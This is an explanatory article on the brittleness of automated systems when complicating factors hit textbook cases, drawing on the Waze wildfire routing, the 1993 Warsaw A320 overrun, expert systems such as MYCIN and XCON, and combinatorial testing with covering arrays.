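# Brittleness of automated systems when complications are added to textbook cases

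## What makes a case a textbook case, and when is an automated system brittle?

An automated system is brittle if it tends to perform well on the cases its designers planned for but fail sharply, usually without warning, on other cases. The problem arises wherever a machine diagnoses, plans or advises and a person acts on the result, whether in a clinical laboratory, a cockpit, a control room, a repair shop or a car with a navigation app. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, were examining brittleness by the 1980s, when companies had begun to sell programs that imitated the judgment of specialists.

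When a driver hits a traffic jam on Interstate 405 in Los Angeles on a normal weekday, Waze, an app that relies largely on information from other drivers, detects the jam and reroutes the driver onto quieter streets. Quiet streets are usually fast, so the driver saves time. In December 2017 the same response went wrong during the Skirball wildfire, which had closed the freeway. Streets in the neighborhoods beside it were quiet because people had fled the fire. According to USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017), the app directed one of the newspaper's reporters, who was trying to reach the Getty Center museum, onto a road into the heart of Bel Air, where a police officer at the intersection was turning cars back. Officials told the local news site LAist that some drivers had ended up in neighborhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders.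 Paul Koretz, a city councilman, argued in a motion covered by MyNewsLA that the apps routed drivers there because their data showed no traffic in those areas.

The evidence here is press reports and drivers' complaints, and the companies disputed some of it. Waze told USA Today that on any given day its maps would have shown the burning neighborhoods as off limits within an hour or two. CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* reports that a Los Angeles police spokesman, responding after reports that the force wanted drivers to avoid the apps altogether, said only that people should use them with caution near the fires. Still, nobody seems to have disputed the basic sequence of events, and it supplies most of the vocabulary for the subject.

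The everyday jam is a textbook case: it meets all the conditions for which someone wrote a standard response. The evacuation is a complicating factor, a further fact about the case that makes the standard response wrong or insufficient. And the switch to quieter streets is a pre-defined response, meaning an action or conclusion that designers fix in advance and that the system triggers when stated conditions hold. The paired terms come from work on how people handle trouble in hospitals, aircraft and power plants. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, contrast an incident that arrives as "a textbook version of a well practiced plan" with one that brings several complicating factors along with it. (David Woods, an engineering researcher, is a co-author of much of the early literature on brittleness; Richard Cook was a physician in a department of anesthesia.)

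A textbook case is one that fits a particular response, even if the case is difficult or rare, so a case can become textbook or stop being textbook when the response changes. Google, which owns Waze, now tells public authorities that the app can steer drivers around an official evacuation zone if the authorities supply the zone's boundaries in advance. Evacuation is then a condition the designers provided for when a fire is inside such a zone, but it remains a complicating factor when nobody has drawn one.

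The fit is also a matter of degree. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, describe situations that move from textbook to non-routine to exceptional as complicating factors accumulate. In their example, controllers on the ground noticed an unexpected drop in hydraulic fluid in one of a space shuttle's auxiliary power units a few minutes into its ascent. The most urgent question was whether to abort, which the crew would have to do if the leak rate exceeded a predefined limit. The controllers quickly found that the rate was below the limit and let the shuttle go on to orbit. The limit did not cover what to do next, and working that out took a growing number of people. Controllers changed the order in which the crew would shut down the power units, to learn more about the leak, and then had to work out with the engineers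 what it meant for a planned docking with the Mir space station.

### How an expert system worked

Much of the research on brittleness concerns expert systems, which are programs that apply rules or models taken from human specialists to diagnose, plan or advise. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982), a tutorial for people who build such systems, divides the simplest design into a memory, which holds the facts established so far, and an inference method, which draws further facts from them and adds those to the memory.

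The specialist's knowledge often took the form of if-then rules. The tutorial gives an example from MYCIN, a program that helped select antibiotics for patients with bacteria in the blood. The rule applies when the infection is a primary bacteremia (an infection of the bloodstream itself), the culture came from a part of the body that is normally sterile, and the organism probably entered through the gut. The program then concludes that the organism is bacteroides, a kind of gut bacterium, and rates the evidence 0.7 on a scale where 1 is certainty, which means it is strong but not conclusive.

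In a typical consultation, a program of this type asks questions and stores the user's typed answers in memory as facts. It compares those facts with the conditions of its rules. When a rule's conditions hold, the program adds the rule's conclusion to memory, and that conclusion may satisfy a condition of another rule. MYCIN kept the evidence for a hypothesis separate from the evidence against it and used their algebraic sum as its measure of belief. At the end, the user receives a conclusion or a few candidates with numbers beside them.

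If no rule refers to a fact about the patient, that fact has no effect on the result, even if it changes the physician's whole understanding of the case. Some designers in the early 1980s knew that users disliked this. Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), described with evident disapproval a proposal to let physicians enter facts they thought important even when the program would not use them. The aim was to make physicians more willing to accept the program's answer.

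Stefik and colleagues acknowledged that the simplest design makes strong assumptions. The data and the rules must be reliable. They must also not change, because the program cannot withdraw a fact that is no longer true. And the number of possible solutions must be small, since a computer that takes 25 milliseconds for each one needs about a day to go through ten factorial of them, or some 3.6 million. Stefik and colleagues remark that most real tasks do not meet these requirements, though people who have not looked closely at problem solving tend to believe that most problems do. Most of their tutorial is therefore about more elaborate designs that relax the requirements one at a time. An early example is MYCIN, which used numbers to handle uncertain evidence. The builders of expert systems thus knew about noisy data and changing conditions as general problems, but a particular complication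 in a particular case is harder to provide for.

Woods's 1985 article describes a typical session with a hypothetical program of this kind, in which the user starts the session, the machine controls data gathering and offers a solution, and the user may ask for an explanation before accepting or overriding the solution. The user's role is narrow, limited to supplying data to the machine and catching its bad answers. Woods objected that designers were judging the machine alone, by whether its solutions were usually correct, when what matters in practice is how well the person and the machine perform together. He called the pair a joint cognitive system (hereafter "joint system"). According to Woods, a badly arranged pair can perform worse than the machine alone.

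According to the newspaper's account of the Los Angeles case, the app gave the paper's reporter a bad route, but a police officer at the intersection kept drivers from following it any further. The joint system of app, driver and police therefore worked even though the app had failed. Studies of brittleness have to collect evidence on both the app and the joint system, and judge each separately.

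### Robust, brittle and poor strategies

Woods and Cook sort strategies into three grades. A robust strategy works well across a wide range of circumstances, though it cannot guarantee success. A brittle strategy works well under a limited set of conditions and breaks down outside them. A poor strategy is very vulnerable to breakdown from the start. Woods and Cook were describing how practitioners and organizations settle conflicts between goals, but the grades also apply to machines because they depend only on how performance changes with circumstances.

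*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes an aircraft that has had its wings de-iced and then joins the queue for takeoff. The de-icing fluid loses its effect with time. If the crew leave the queue for another treatment, they lose their place and add to the delay; if they stay, ice may build up. Always staying in the queue is a brittle strategy. It works on most days, when the queue moves and the fluid lasts, but on a day with a long queue and steady freezing rain it can kill everyone on board. The book notes several crashes in which crews had, in hindsight, accepted too long a wait. Tracking the time since treatment and going back when it runs long is a more robust strategy, although the crew may still misjudge the weather. Skipping the de-icing altogether would be a poor strategy, because its danger would show even on an ordinary day.

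Testing tends to reveal poor strategies early, but brittle ones can survive a good deal of it. Suppose that 95 of every 100 cases are textbook cases. A program that solves all of those and none of the rest scores 95 percent. So does a program that solves 95 percent of the textbook cases and 95 percent of the complicated ones. The two are equally good by the "usually correct" standard that Woods complained of, but the first fails on every complicated case. To distinguish them, a test has to deliberately include complicated cases and report their results separately.

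The same thing happens after a system goes into service. Woods and Cook point out that when a design adds to people's burdens mainly in non-textbook situations, its flaws stay hidden for long periods. The system seems to work, and when it breaks down, the failure looks mysterious and observers tend to blame it on "pilot error".

### Bugs, broken parts and attacks

Automated systems also fail for reasons that have little to do with brittleness. In September 2026 Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open, and sent drivers onto a single-track country road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reported that residents of three Perthshire villages could not leave their homes by car, and *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) attributed the problem to a software glitch. This failure only superficially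 resembles the one in Los Angeles, because the app had its facts wrong, and a detour would have been the proper response if the A9 really had been closed. In Bel Air the streets really were empty, and the app's error was in how it used that information.

Brittleness also differs from component failure and deliberate attack. If a phone's satellite receiver fails, the navigation app loses its position on both easy and hard routes, and a new receiver fixes the problem. In a deliberate attack, someone wants the system to fail, such as a person who reports an imaginary traffic jam to clear the road for himself. A brittle system can fail without an attacker, though an attacker who knows where it is brittle can exploit that. In the clearest cases of brittleness, every part works, the data are accurate as far as they go, and the program does what its designers intended.

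Real incidents are not always so easy to classify. Waze's directions pointed toward the fire because the app favored empty streets. In its 2017 defense, Waze in effect blamed late maps, which implies that a faster update would have solved the problem, but the delay explains only how long the bad directions lasted.

Researchers also differ on what counts as brittleness. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, list four sources. Designers may be unable to anticipate every scenario. They may knowingly use an oversimplified model to save money or time, or because the technology allows nothing better. They may fail to foresee how their own system will behave in some situation. Or they may implement the intended design incorrectly, which includes ordinary programming errors. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues argue that any instructions, whether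 on paper or on a screen, are brittle when people follow them by rote, because it is hard to build in ways of coping with novel situations or recovering from mistakes, including mistakes in the instructions themselves.

The definition excludes programming errors for a practical reason. A programmer can fix a bug by making the program match its design, but this can't fix a brittle program, which already matches its design. The second item on the list from Smith et al. does belong in the definition. Contrary to a common impression, designers sometimes know about a complication and leave it out anyway.

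### The three core studies

Three experiments had people work with software that was liable to fail in this way. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in equipment. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, first published in 1996, had 32 medical technologists use software to identify antibodies in patients' blood. The software either completed parts of the analysis on request or monitored the technologist's work and commented on apparent mistakes, a design known as critiquing. Smith et al. gave 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots one of three versions of a flight-planning tool that differed in the computer's role.

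The flight-planning software that Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) described in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* resembled MYCIN only loosely. It searched for the shortest route that stayed within set limits on turbulence and precipitation, rather than working through a chain of if-then rules about symptoms and causes. But the search relied on a model of the world that its designers had fixed beforehand. Layton and colleagues use "brittleness" for what can happen when such a model is incomplete and a situation arises that the designers did not anticipate.

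## Why does a fixed response fail when a complicating factor is added?

A pre-defined response depends only on its stated conditions, so a complicating factor can do harm in two ways. It may make the response wrong even though the conditions are met, as the evacuation did in Los Angeles. It may also keep the conditions from being met when someone badly needs the response, as happened to an airliner in Warsaw in 1993.

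### How the response and the case come apart

Rules usually depend on conditions that nobody wrote down. *Robustness and Transparency in Intelligent Systems*, Davis's paper on automation for a planned space station, gives the example of a program that displays a warning when carbon dioxide passes a threshold. Even this simple program depends on its designer's assumption that the gas spreads evenly through the cabin. If a fan stops and carbon dioxide collects around a sleeping astronaut, a sensor at the other end of the cabin may still register a safe level, so the warning never appears.

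Many diagnostic programs also assume that only one thing has broken. Suppose both speakers in a stereo go silent. Each speaker's silence could come from its own cable or from the amplifier. Only the amplifier could have silenced both, so a program that assumes a single fault will identify it as the cause. If a dog has chewed through both cables, the program is wrong even though all its data are correct. Stefik and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are often useful, because the alternative is to consider a great many combinations of faults. But they add that the assumption may turn out to be unwarranted partway through a diagnosis, and the program then needs a way to undo its earlier conclusions.

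One fault can also mask another. If the amplifier is dead, nobody can hear that the left speaker is torn, and the owner finds out only after paying for a new amplifier. Allowing for two faults doesn't help much, because the second produces no symptom to reason from. Alarms can also mask each other. According to Davis, so many went off during the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that operators had trouble detecting individual alarms, let alone interpreting them.

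Other failures occur when a system treats a changing process as static, as the simplest expert systems do with their stored facts and alarms do with fixed limits. Stefik and colleagues use the example of a patient on a breathing machine after surgery to show that what counts as an alarm should depend on the time and the situation. A slow breathing rate may be what the staff have set on the machine, but an hour later, when the patient is breathing unaided, the same rate may be a danger sign.

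Two responses can each be reasonable and still conflict. In July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev airliner were on a collision course near Lake Constance. Their collision-avoidance systems instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend, but an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed the collision-avoidance system, so both aircraft descended and collided. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, attribute the collision to ambiguous procedures for the collision-avoidance system, combined with unusual procedures in the control room. They also cite research showing that ten years later some crews would still follow a controller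 over the system, and that in some of those cases the crews were right to do so.

These mismatches would matter less if the machine could detect them, but usually it cannot. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines, and Woods uses the phrase for systems that cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Such a system does what would be right if its model were correct. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software received false readings from a single sensor indicating that the nose was far too high, so it pushed the nose down. After each push, the software could start again five seconds later because the false reading still met its condition. The two crashes killed 346 people. These are not pure cases of brittleness, because a part had failed, but a comparison with a second sensor could have exposed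 the false reading.

### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. The fullest account is *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw.

An A320 has wheel brakes, but at high speed it depends heavily on two other devices. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that swing up and destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight rests on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn part of the engines' thrust forward. On this aircraft, software locked both devices until certain conditions held:

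- The spoilers would extend only if the aircraft's weight had compressed the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which took at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both gears were turning at a speed equivalent to more than 72 knots.
- The reversers would deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. Wheel speed did not count.

The wheel brakes had a separate condition. In their primary mode, they worked only once the wheels on both gears had reached 80 percent of a reference speed that a computer calculated. The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

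The investigators do not explain why the lock existed, but designers would want one because a reverser that opens in flight can destroy an aircraft. This happened to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand in 1991, killing all 223 people on board. The designers therefore needed a reliable sign that the aircraft was on the ground, and compressed shock absorbers are a good one on a normal landing. The aircraft comes down on both main gears at about the recommended speed, the wings lose lift, the aircraft's weight compresses the shock absorbers, and the lock releases almost at once.

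A storm front was crossing the Warsaw airfield. Crews who had landed earlier had reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind along the approach, so the Lufthansa crew flew faster than usual as a safety margin. The airline's manual allowed up to 20 extra knots if the runway was long enough. The tower reported wind of 25 km/h from 160 degrees, which meant a light headwind on this runway with some crosswind from the right. But the airport's wind figures were averages, and they reached the tower late. The flight recorder shows an 18-knot tailwind at touchdown, above the aircraft's operating limit of 10 knots. A cockpit display also showed the wind, and the crew discussed the change but did not act on it.

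To counter the crosswind, the pilot landed with the right wing low. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw reconstructed what followed from the flight recorder:

| Seconds after first contact | Meters past the start of the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main gear touches the runway |
| 3 | 1,028 | Nose gear touches |
| 4 | 1,112 | Pilot selects full reverse thrust, without effect |
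| 9 | 1,525 | Left main gear touches and the lock releases |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers reach full extension |
| about 13 | about 1,830 | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

In those first nine seconds, the aircraft used about 750 meters of runway with none of its braking devices working. It hit an embankment 90 meters beyond the end of the runway.

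The aircraft's speed mattered as well as the left wheel being off the ground, which most accounts of the accident concentrate on. Clive Leyman, who had been responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, estimated in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) that at 152 knots the wings were still holding up 51.5 of the aircraft's nearly 59 tonnes. That left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels, enough to compress one shock absorber but not two. At 120 knots the wheels would have carried 26.7 tonnes. By Leyman's estimate, the lock would therefore have held for about four seconds even if the pilot had landed with the wings level.

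The spoilers' alternative condition, wheel speed, did not trigger them either. The left wheels were not on the runway. The right wheels were, but three of the four main tires were badly worn, the runway was under several millimeters of water, and the aircraft was probably aquaplaning from the start. An aquaplaning tire rides on the water and has too little grip to spin up. Aquaplaning also weakened the braking for the rest of the landing roll.

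For most of those nine seconds, the right main gear and the nose gear were on the runway and the recorded height was zero, yet the lock stayed on because the designers had not included this evidence in the conditions for releasing it. The crew had also responded to complications in standard ways, adding speed for wind shear and lowering a wing for a crosswind. Each adjustment made it harder to meet the conditions for braking.

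Leyman calculated that the logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, only 3 knots more than Lufthansa's manual allowed. Airbus's manual set the limit at 15 knots above normal. At a height of 50 feet, the aircraft was flying at 158.8 knots, about 29 more than the recommended 130.

The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw put the crew's decisions first among the causes of the accident, noting that the crew could still have abandoned the landing. It said the braking design also affected their actions. Leyman thought it unhelpful to single out one cause. He calculated that the aircraft needed 3,160 meters to stop in the actual conditions. It would have needed 2,745 meters without the delay to the spoilers and brakes, or 2,700 with the extra speed held to 20 knots. Either change alone would have kept it on the runway. His view seems right, so Warsaw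 is good evidence of how a fixed response can fail but weaker evidence that the failure was decisive. The investigators asked Airbus to study whether crews could deploy the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the logic. Leyman had heard informally that Airbus later added logic to reduce lift partially at touchdown.

### Associations and causal models

The lock used a compressed shock absorber as a sign of being on the ground, but its conditions didn't represent why the two normally go together. Many expert systems relied on this kind of knowledge, which researchers often call shallow. Davis calls their rules empirical associations because they record what specialists have seen occur together, whether or not anyone can explain why. In his example, a program concludes that a college student with fatigue, fever and a sore throat probably has mononucleosis.

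A rule like this is useful, and Davis grants that it is often the only option in fields with no good theory. But suppose the student came back last week from a region with malaria. The rule's conditions still hold, but its conclusion is now much less safe. Because the rule contains no reason for its conclusion, the program cannot work out whether the trip matters. It also cannot handle a case that almost fits. Davis points out that these programs have no notion of "almost", and says this is why their performance can drop sharply after a small change in the problem.

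A causal model includes the steps between a cause and its effect. When an aircraft lands, the wings lose lift, the weight moves to the wheels, and the weight compresses the shock absorbers. Anyone who reasons through those steps can see, without having met the case before, that a fast aircraft may be on the ground with its shock absorbers still extended because its wings are still carrying it. A simple association between landing and compressed shock absorbers leaves out those steps, so it breaks when any of them fails and cannot be used to work out which one failed or what happens as a result.

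Davis's main example is the second space shuttle mission. The shuttle had three fuel cells, which made electricity by combining hydrogen and oxygen and produced water as a by-product. Before launch, the meters that checked the water for contamination gave high readings. Engineers had seen this before but couldn't explain it, and they treated it as a familiar anomaly. Three hours into the events Davis recounts, one cell began to deliver less power. High readings and falling power together suggested that the cell was flooding with water. Purging it would have removed the water, but the controllers decided against this because chemicals from the cell might have solidified in a pipe that all three cells shared. They eventually shut the cell down.

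About an hour later, engineers on the ground recognized a danger that was not on any list. With the cell off, pressure on its hydrogen and oxygen sides could fall at different rates, and if the difference grew large enough, gas could bubble across and explode. So controllers restarted the cell with its supply valves closed to use up the remaining gas. Analysis after the mission showed that a small particle had blocked a nozzle and stopped the water from draining, and that the meter had been right.

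The engineers used both kinds of knowledge. Their association (this meter often reads high for no reason) misled them, and they recovered by reasoning from how the parts were connected and from some basic chemistry. Davis wanted computers to be able to do the same, but he was proposing research, and people did all the reasoning in his example. The case supports his claim that causal models are more robust, but it does not show how much of that robustness a program could achieve.

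Causal models also have limits, as Davis insists. A model is useful because it leaves things out, but any omission may turn out to matter. Shuttle astronauts once failed to attach a device to the Solar Max satellite because their otherwise accurate model of it lacked some hardware that had been added near the attachment point without being recorded. Similarly, a designer who treats a circuit as purely digital may produce a design that is correct on paper but fails because of analog effects, such as the exact shape of a voltage change.

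Davis argues that adding to a model to cover more complications also makes it harder to find out whether the model depends on an assumption that does not hold in the present case. He recommends that designers state a model's assumptions openly, so that a person considering overriding the machine can compare them with the situation. A causal model usually covers more complications than a list of associations, but a program that uses one can respond just as rigidly to a case the model does not cover.

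### Has a system that worked as designed failed?

The software at Warsaw did what its designers intended, so it did not fail under a narrow definition of automation failure, which covers only malfunctions and sudden losses of function. It did fail under a broad definition, which covers any behavior the operator did not expect. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argued that definitions at both extremes weaken researchers' models of how people perform when automation goes wrong. They reviewed three aviation events that the narrow definition handles badly.

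Feary and Roth describe a February 2009 accident at Amsterdam in which a Boeing 737 approached the airport with a failed radio altimeter, an instrument that measures height above the ground. The crew knew about the failure, which did not affect manual flight, but they did not realize that the altimeter was also sending false data to the autothrottle, the system that controls engine power. The autothrottle responded as it would have for any aircraft at the reported height. This left too little thrust for the approach, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. The cockpit indication was the same for this autothrottle behavior and another, and the crew expected the other.

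Skraaning and Jamieson classify automation failures by type. *Elementary* failures are losses of function, for example when the power goes out. In *systemic* failures, the automation may work as intended but act on bad data or outside the conditions it was designed for. Most brittleness falls into this category. *Interaction breakdowns* occur when the design prevents operators from seeing what the automation is doing. Slips and misconceptions by people and organizations form a separate group.

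They had a practical reason for drawing these lines. Skraaning and Jamieson run experiments themselves, and they thought that researchers were testing people on too few kinds of failure. The driving researchers Kanaan and Donmez, who used the taxonomy to sort published experiments on automated driving, found only two that involved a systemic failure. Yet the real world seems to supply plenty. Feary and Roth cite Boeing figures for 75 fatal airliner accidents between 2003 and 2012, in most of which no major component failed and the aircraft's systems worked as designed. (That count presumably includes many accidents in which automation played little part.)

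The article drew fifteen replies. Roth, the lead author of the 1987 troubleshooting study, examined the Fukushima nuclear accident and added a class of failures that come from a lack of foresight in design. She doubted that a given case's category mattered much. Woods argued that after the 737 MAX crashes, many people counted only the control software as "the automation" and left out the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of stopping the software, which let them say the automation had not failed.

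Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, placed automation failures within a larger system of many people and many machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, thought that the concept of automation failure reaches its limits as the system's boundaries expand, and saw benefits in keeping several definitions. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered a complementary classification that applies an older division of human performance, into skill, rules and knowledge, to machines. They consider current machines' models of the world too poor for knowledge-based performance, which novel cases demand. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, thought that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface shows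 what the automation is doing and whether it has failed or is performing as designed.

Specifying what failed, and by what standard, resolves much of this disagreement. At Warsaw the software met its specification, but the joint system of crew and aircraft failed to stop on the runway. Neither fact establishes who was to blame.

In their response, the taxonomy's creators agreed that they should have included lack of foresight, shared the objection to narrow boundaries, and published a revised version. But they refused to apply the term to every bad outcome, because nobody could then design an experiment around it. They also sharply criticized the literal-minded machine as a good story that gives experimenters little to test. This seems too harsh, because an experimenter can give people a machine whose model is known to be incomplete, present a case outside that model, and record whether they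 notice. The studies of troubleshooting, blood typing and flight planning had done roughly that by 1997.

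## Can designers anticipate the complications?

Optimists argue that designers do not have to foresee every complication before a system goes into service. Designers can record each failure, work out what the program lacked and add a rule for it. After years of this, the program should handle more and more cases and rarely fail. The history of one of the best-known expert systems of the 1980s largely supports this view.

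### The growth of XCON

The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let buyers of its VAX-11 computers choose from some 400 components. A typical system contained about 90, and most systems were one of a kind, so someone had to check every order for missing parts and work out how the rest fitted together. After several attempts with conventional software failed, DEC turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote an expert system called R1, which DEC later renamed XCON.

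*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes a prototype with about 250 rules that could configure simple orders correctly by April 1979. McDermott guessed it had about half the knowledge it needed. Over the next five months he gave it more orders, showed its output to DEC's specialists and turned their objections into new rules. By September it had about 750 rules, so the special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

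The programming language suited this way of working. When two rules applied at once, and one included all the other's conditions plus at least one more, the more specific rule took precedence. A programmer could therefore add an exception without changing the general rule. For example, a general rule might put any circuit module in the next free slot, while a more specific one might check for panel space first if the module was a multiplexer.

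XCON went into regular use in January 1980 and kept growing. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), an insider's account from DEC, put it at 2,500 rules. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) put it at about 3,500, which had taken more than 50 person-years of work. By then XCON was configuring over 97 percent of DEC's VAX-11 orders. About half of the added rules refined what the program already did. The rest dealt with new computer models or new tasks, such as laying out cables and racks, so the rule count doesn't measure complications alone.

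XCON needed a lot of upkeep. When a new version of the programming language prompted a rewrite in 1980, McDermott's team cut the rules from 750 to about 500, partly because many of those added piecemeal had overlapped. By the end of the year there were 850. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had reached 6,200 rules, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing them was getting harder. By then DEC was writing a successor in a language designed for easier maintenance. New products must have caused much of this turnover. At AT&T, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, saw similar rates of change for some telephone equipment, and complained that the programmers had no control over when the changes came. Still, Bobrow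 and colleagues thought XCON's maintenance was well worth its high cost.

XCON was a very favorable case for anticipating complications. In the early days a technical editor checked its diagrams before anyone assembled a computer, mistakes wasted time and parts but didn't endanger lives, and a steady flow of orders exposed gaps in the program's knowledge. Designers of aircraft braking logic get few such chances to find gaps. Even so, DEC's specialists mostly recognized complications after the program had mishandled them. McDermott thought they could supply missing knowledge only when a mistake showed them what was missing. He wrote two parts of the job as fixed procedures because the specialists swore, wrongly, that they had already told him everything about them.

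### The arithmetic of combinations

Complications can also occur together, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of complications. As a hypothetical example, if there are 20 possible complications and each occurs independently in 2 percent of cases, the chance that a case has none is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67 percent. About 33 percent of cases therefore have at least one complication, and about 6 percent have two or more.

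| Complications in the case | Possible combinations | Share of cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| One | 20 | 27.2% | 94.0% |
| Two | 190 | 5.3% | 99.3% |
| Three | 1,140 | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| Four or more | 1,047,225 | 0.06% | 100% |

A designer who writes a correct response for the textbook case and one for each single complication needs 21 responses and covers 94 percent of cases. Covering the pairs takes 190 more responses and adds about 5 percentage points. Designers also learn more slowly from failures, because a given pair occurs in only one case in 2,500 and a given trio in one case in 125,000. A program can therefore run for a long time before anyone sees it fail on a particular combination.

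Cases with several complications are more common than the table suggests, because it assumes that complications are independent and real ones tend to occur together. The storm at Warsaw, for example, brought both a shift in the wind and water on the runway. But the table also overstates the designer's task, because most combinations need no response of their own. If an order lacks a power cord and also comes from a customer with unusual requirements, the rule for each problem will probably work. A combination needs separate attention only when its parts interact, so that handling each one correctly is not enough. Engineers can measure how often that happens and how many factors it takes.

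### Testing combinations without testing every case

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger real software failures. Of the 109 medical device recalls with detailed enough records, all but three involved at most two conditions, and the most complex involved four. One device, for example, failed when its altitude adjustment was at zero and its flow was below 2.2 liters per minute, according to Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*. In a web browser and a web server, no failure needed more than six conditions.

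Kuhn and his colleagues also analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. Single conditions triggered 67 percent of the failures, combinations of up to two conditions accounted for 93 percent, and combinations of up to three for 98 percent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, has promoted the practical lesson ever since. NIST (2016) knew of no failure that involved more than six factors.

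If no failure needs more than three conditions, testers can trigger every failure by covering every combination of three. This takes far fewer tests than running every possible case, because each test covers many combinations at once. A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of a chosen size appears at least once. The four tests below cover all pairs for three complications in an aircraft's landing, while running every case would take eight tests.

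| Test | Fast approach | Standing water | One wing low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns of the array contain all four combinations of yes and no. Test 4 could have exposed a weakness in the Warsaw Airbus, whose ground spoilers deployed only if the wheels carried enough weight or spun fast enough. In a fast landing with the wings level, the wheels may carry too little weight, but they still spin up on a dry runway. Standing water may keep them from spinning up, but they carry enough weight in a landing at normal speed. Both conditions fail only when the two complications occur together, and the array includes that pair even if nobody has thought of it.

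The reduction in tests is larger with more factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) gives an array for ten on/off settings, which have 1,024 possible cases. There are 120 ways to pick three of the settings and eight on/off patterns for each pick, which makes 960 three-way combinations. The array covers all 960 in 13 tests. At least eight tests are needed, because each one contains only 120 combinations, one for each pick.

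The number of tests rises steeply with the size of the combinations but slowly with the number of factors. For 20 factors with five values each, covering all three-way combinations takes 444 tests and covering all four-way combinations takes 3,019. With 30 factors, covering all four-way combinations takes only 3,749. A team with a long list of possible complications therefore has little reason to shorten it.

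Testing pairs alone is often not enough. Kuhn and colleagues tried the method on a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 41 versions in which other researchers had planted realistic faults. Tests of all pairs detected 53 percent of the faults, and tests of combinations of up to five detected all of them. In an expert system that planned operations for a NASA spacecraft without human help, pairwise tests found over 80 percent of some kinds of bugs but only about half of others. In *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems*, Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) sum up the later research and say that the method can detect nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

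### What a covering array leaves out

A covering array contains only the factors that somebody listed as columns, so it will not include standing water if nobody thought to list it. Some famous failures involved no unusual combination of factors. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the software failure that destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 required only one operating condition, a horizontal speed higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4. Testing more combinations at speeds the Ariane 4 could reach would not have revealed the fault.

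The choice of test values also matters. Speed can take any value, so testers divide it into a few ranges and test one value from each. If a tester had used the limit in Lufthansa's manual as the "fast" value, the aircraft would probably have passed test 4. The braking logic could handle speeds slightly above that limit, but not the speed at which the aircraft came in at Warsaw.

The order of events can also matter. The shuttle fuel cell described earlier became an explosion risk only after controllers had shut it down, and a list of settings does not capture that sequence. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that their method may work less well for software whose behavior depends on event order.

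Testers also need to know the right answer for every test. This is easy if they are looking only for crashes, but a brittle program usually keeps running and gives a plausible wrong answer. Kuhn and colleagues describe software that can work out the expected answers from a mathematical model of the system, which is how they ran 17,000 tests on the collision-avoidance module in a few minutes. This works well for finding bugs but is much less use against brittleness, because whoever writes the model may leave out the same complications as whoever writes the program. Davis made the general point that methods for producing reliable software help a program match its specification, but unanticipated events are by definition missing from the specification.

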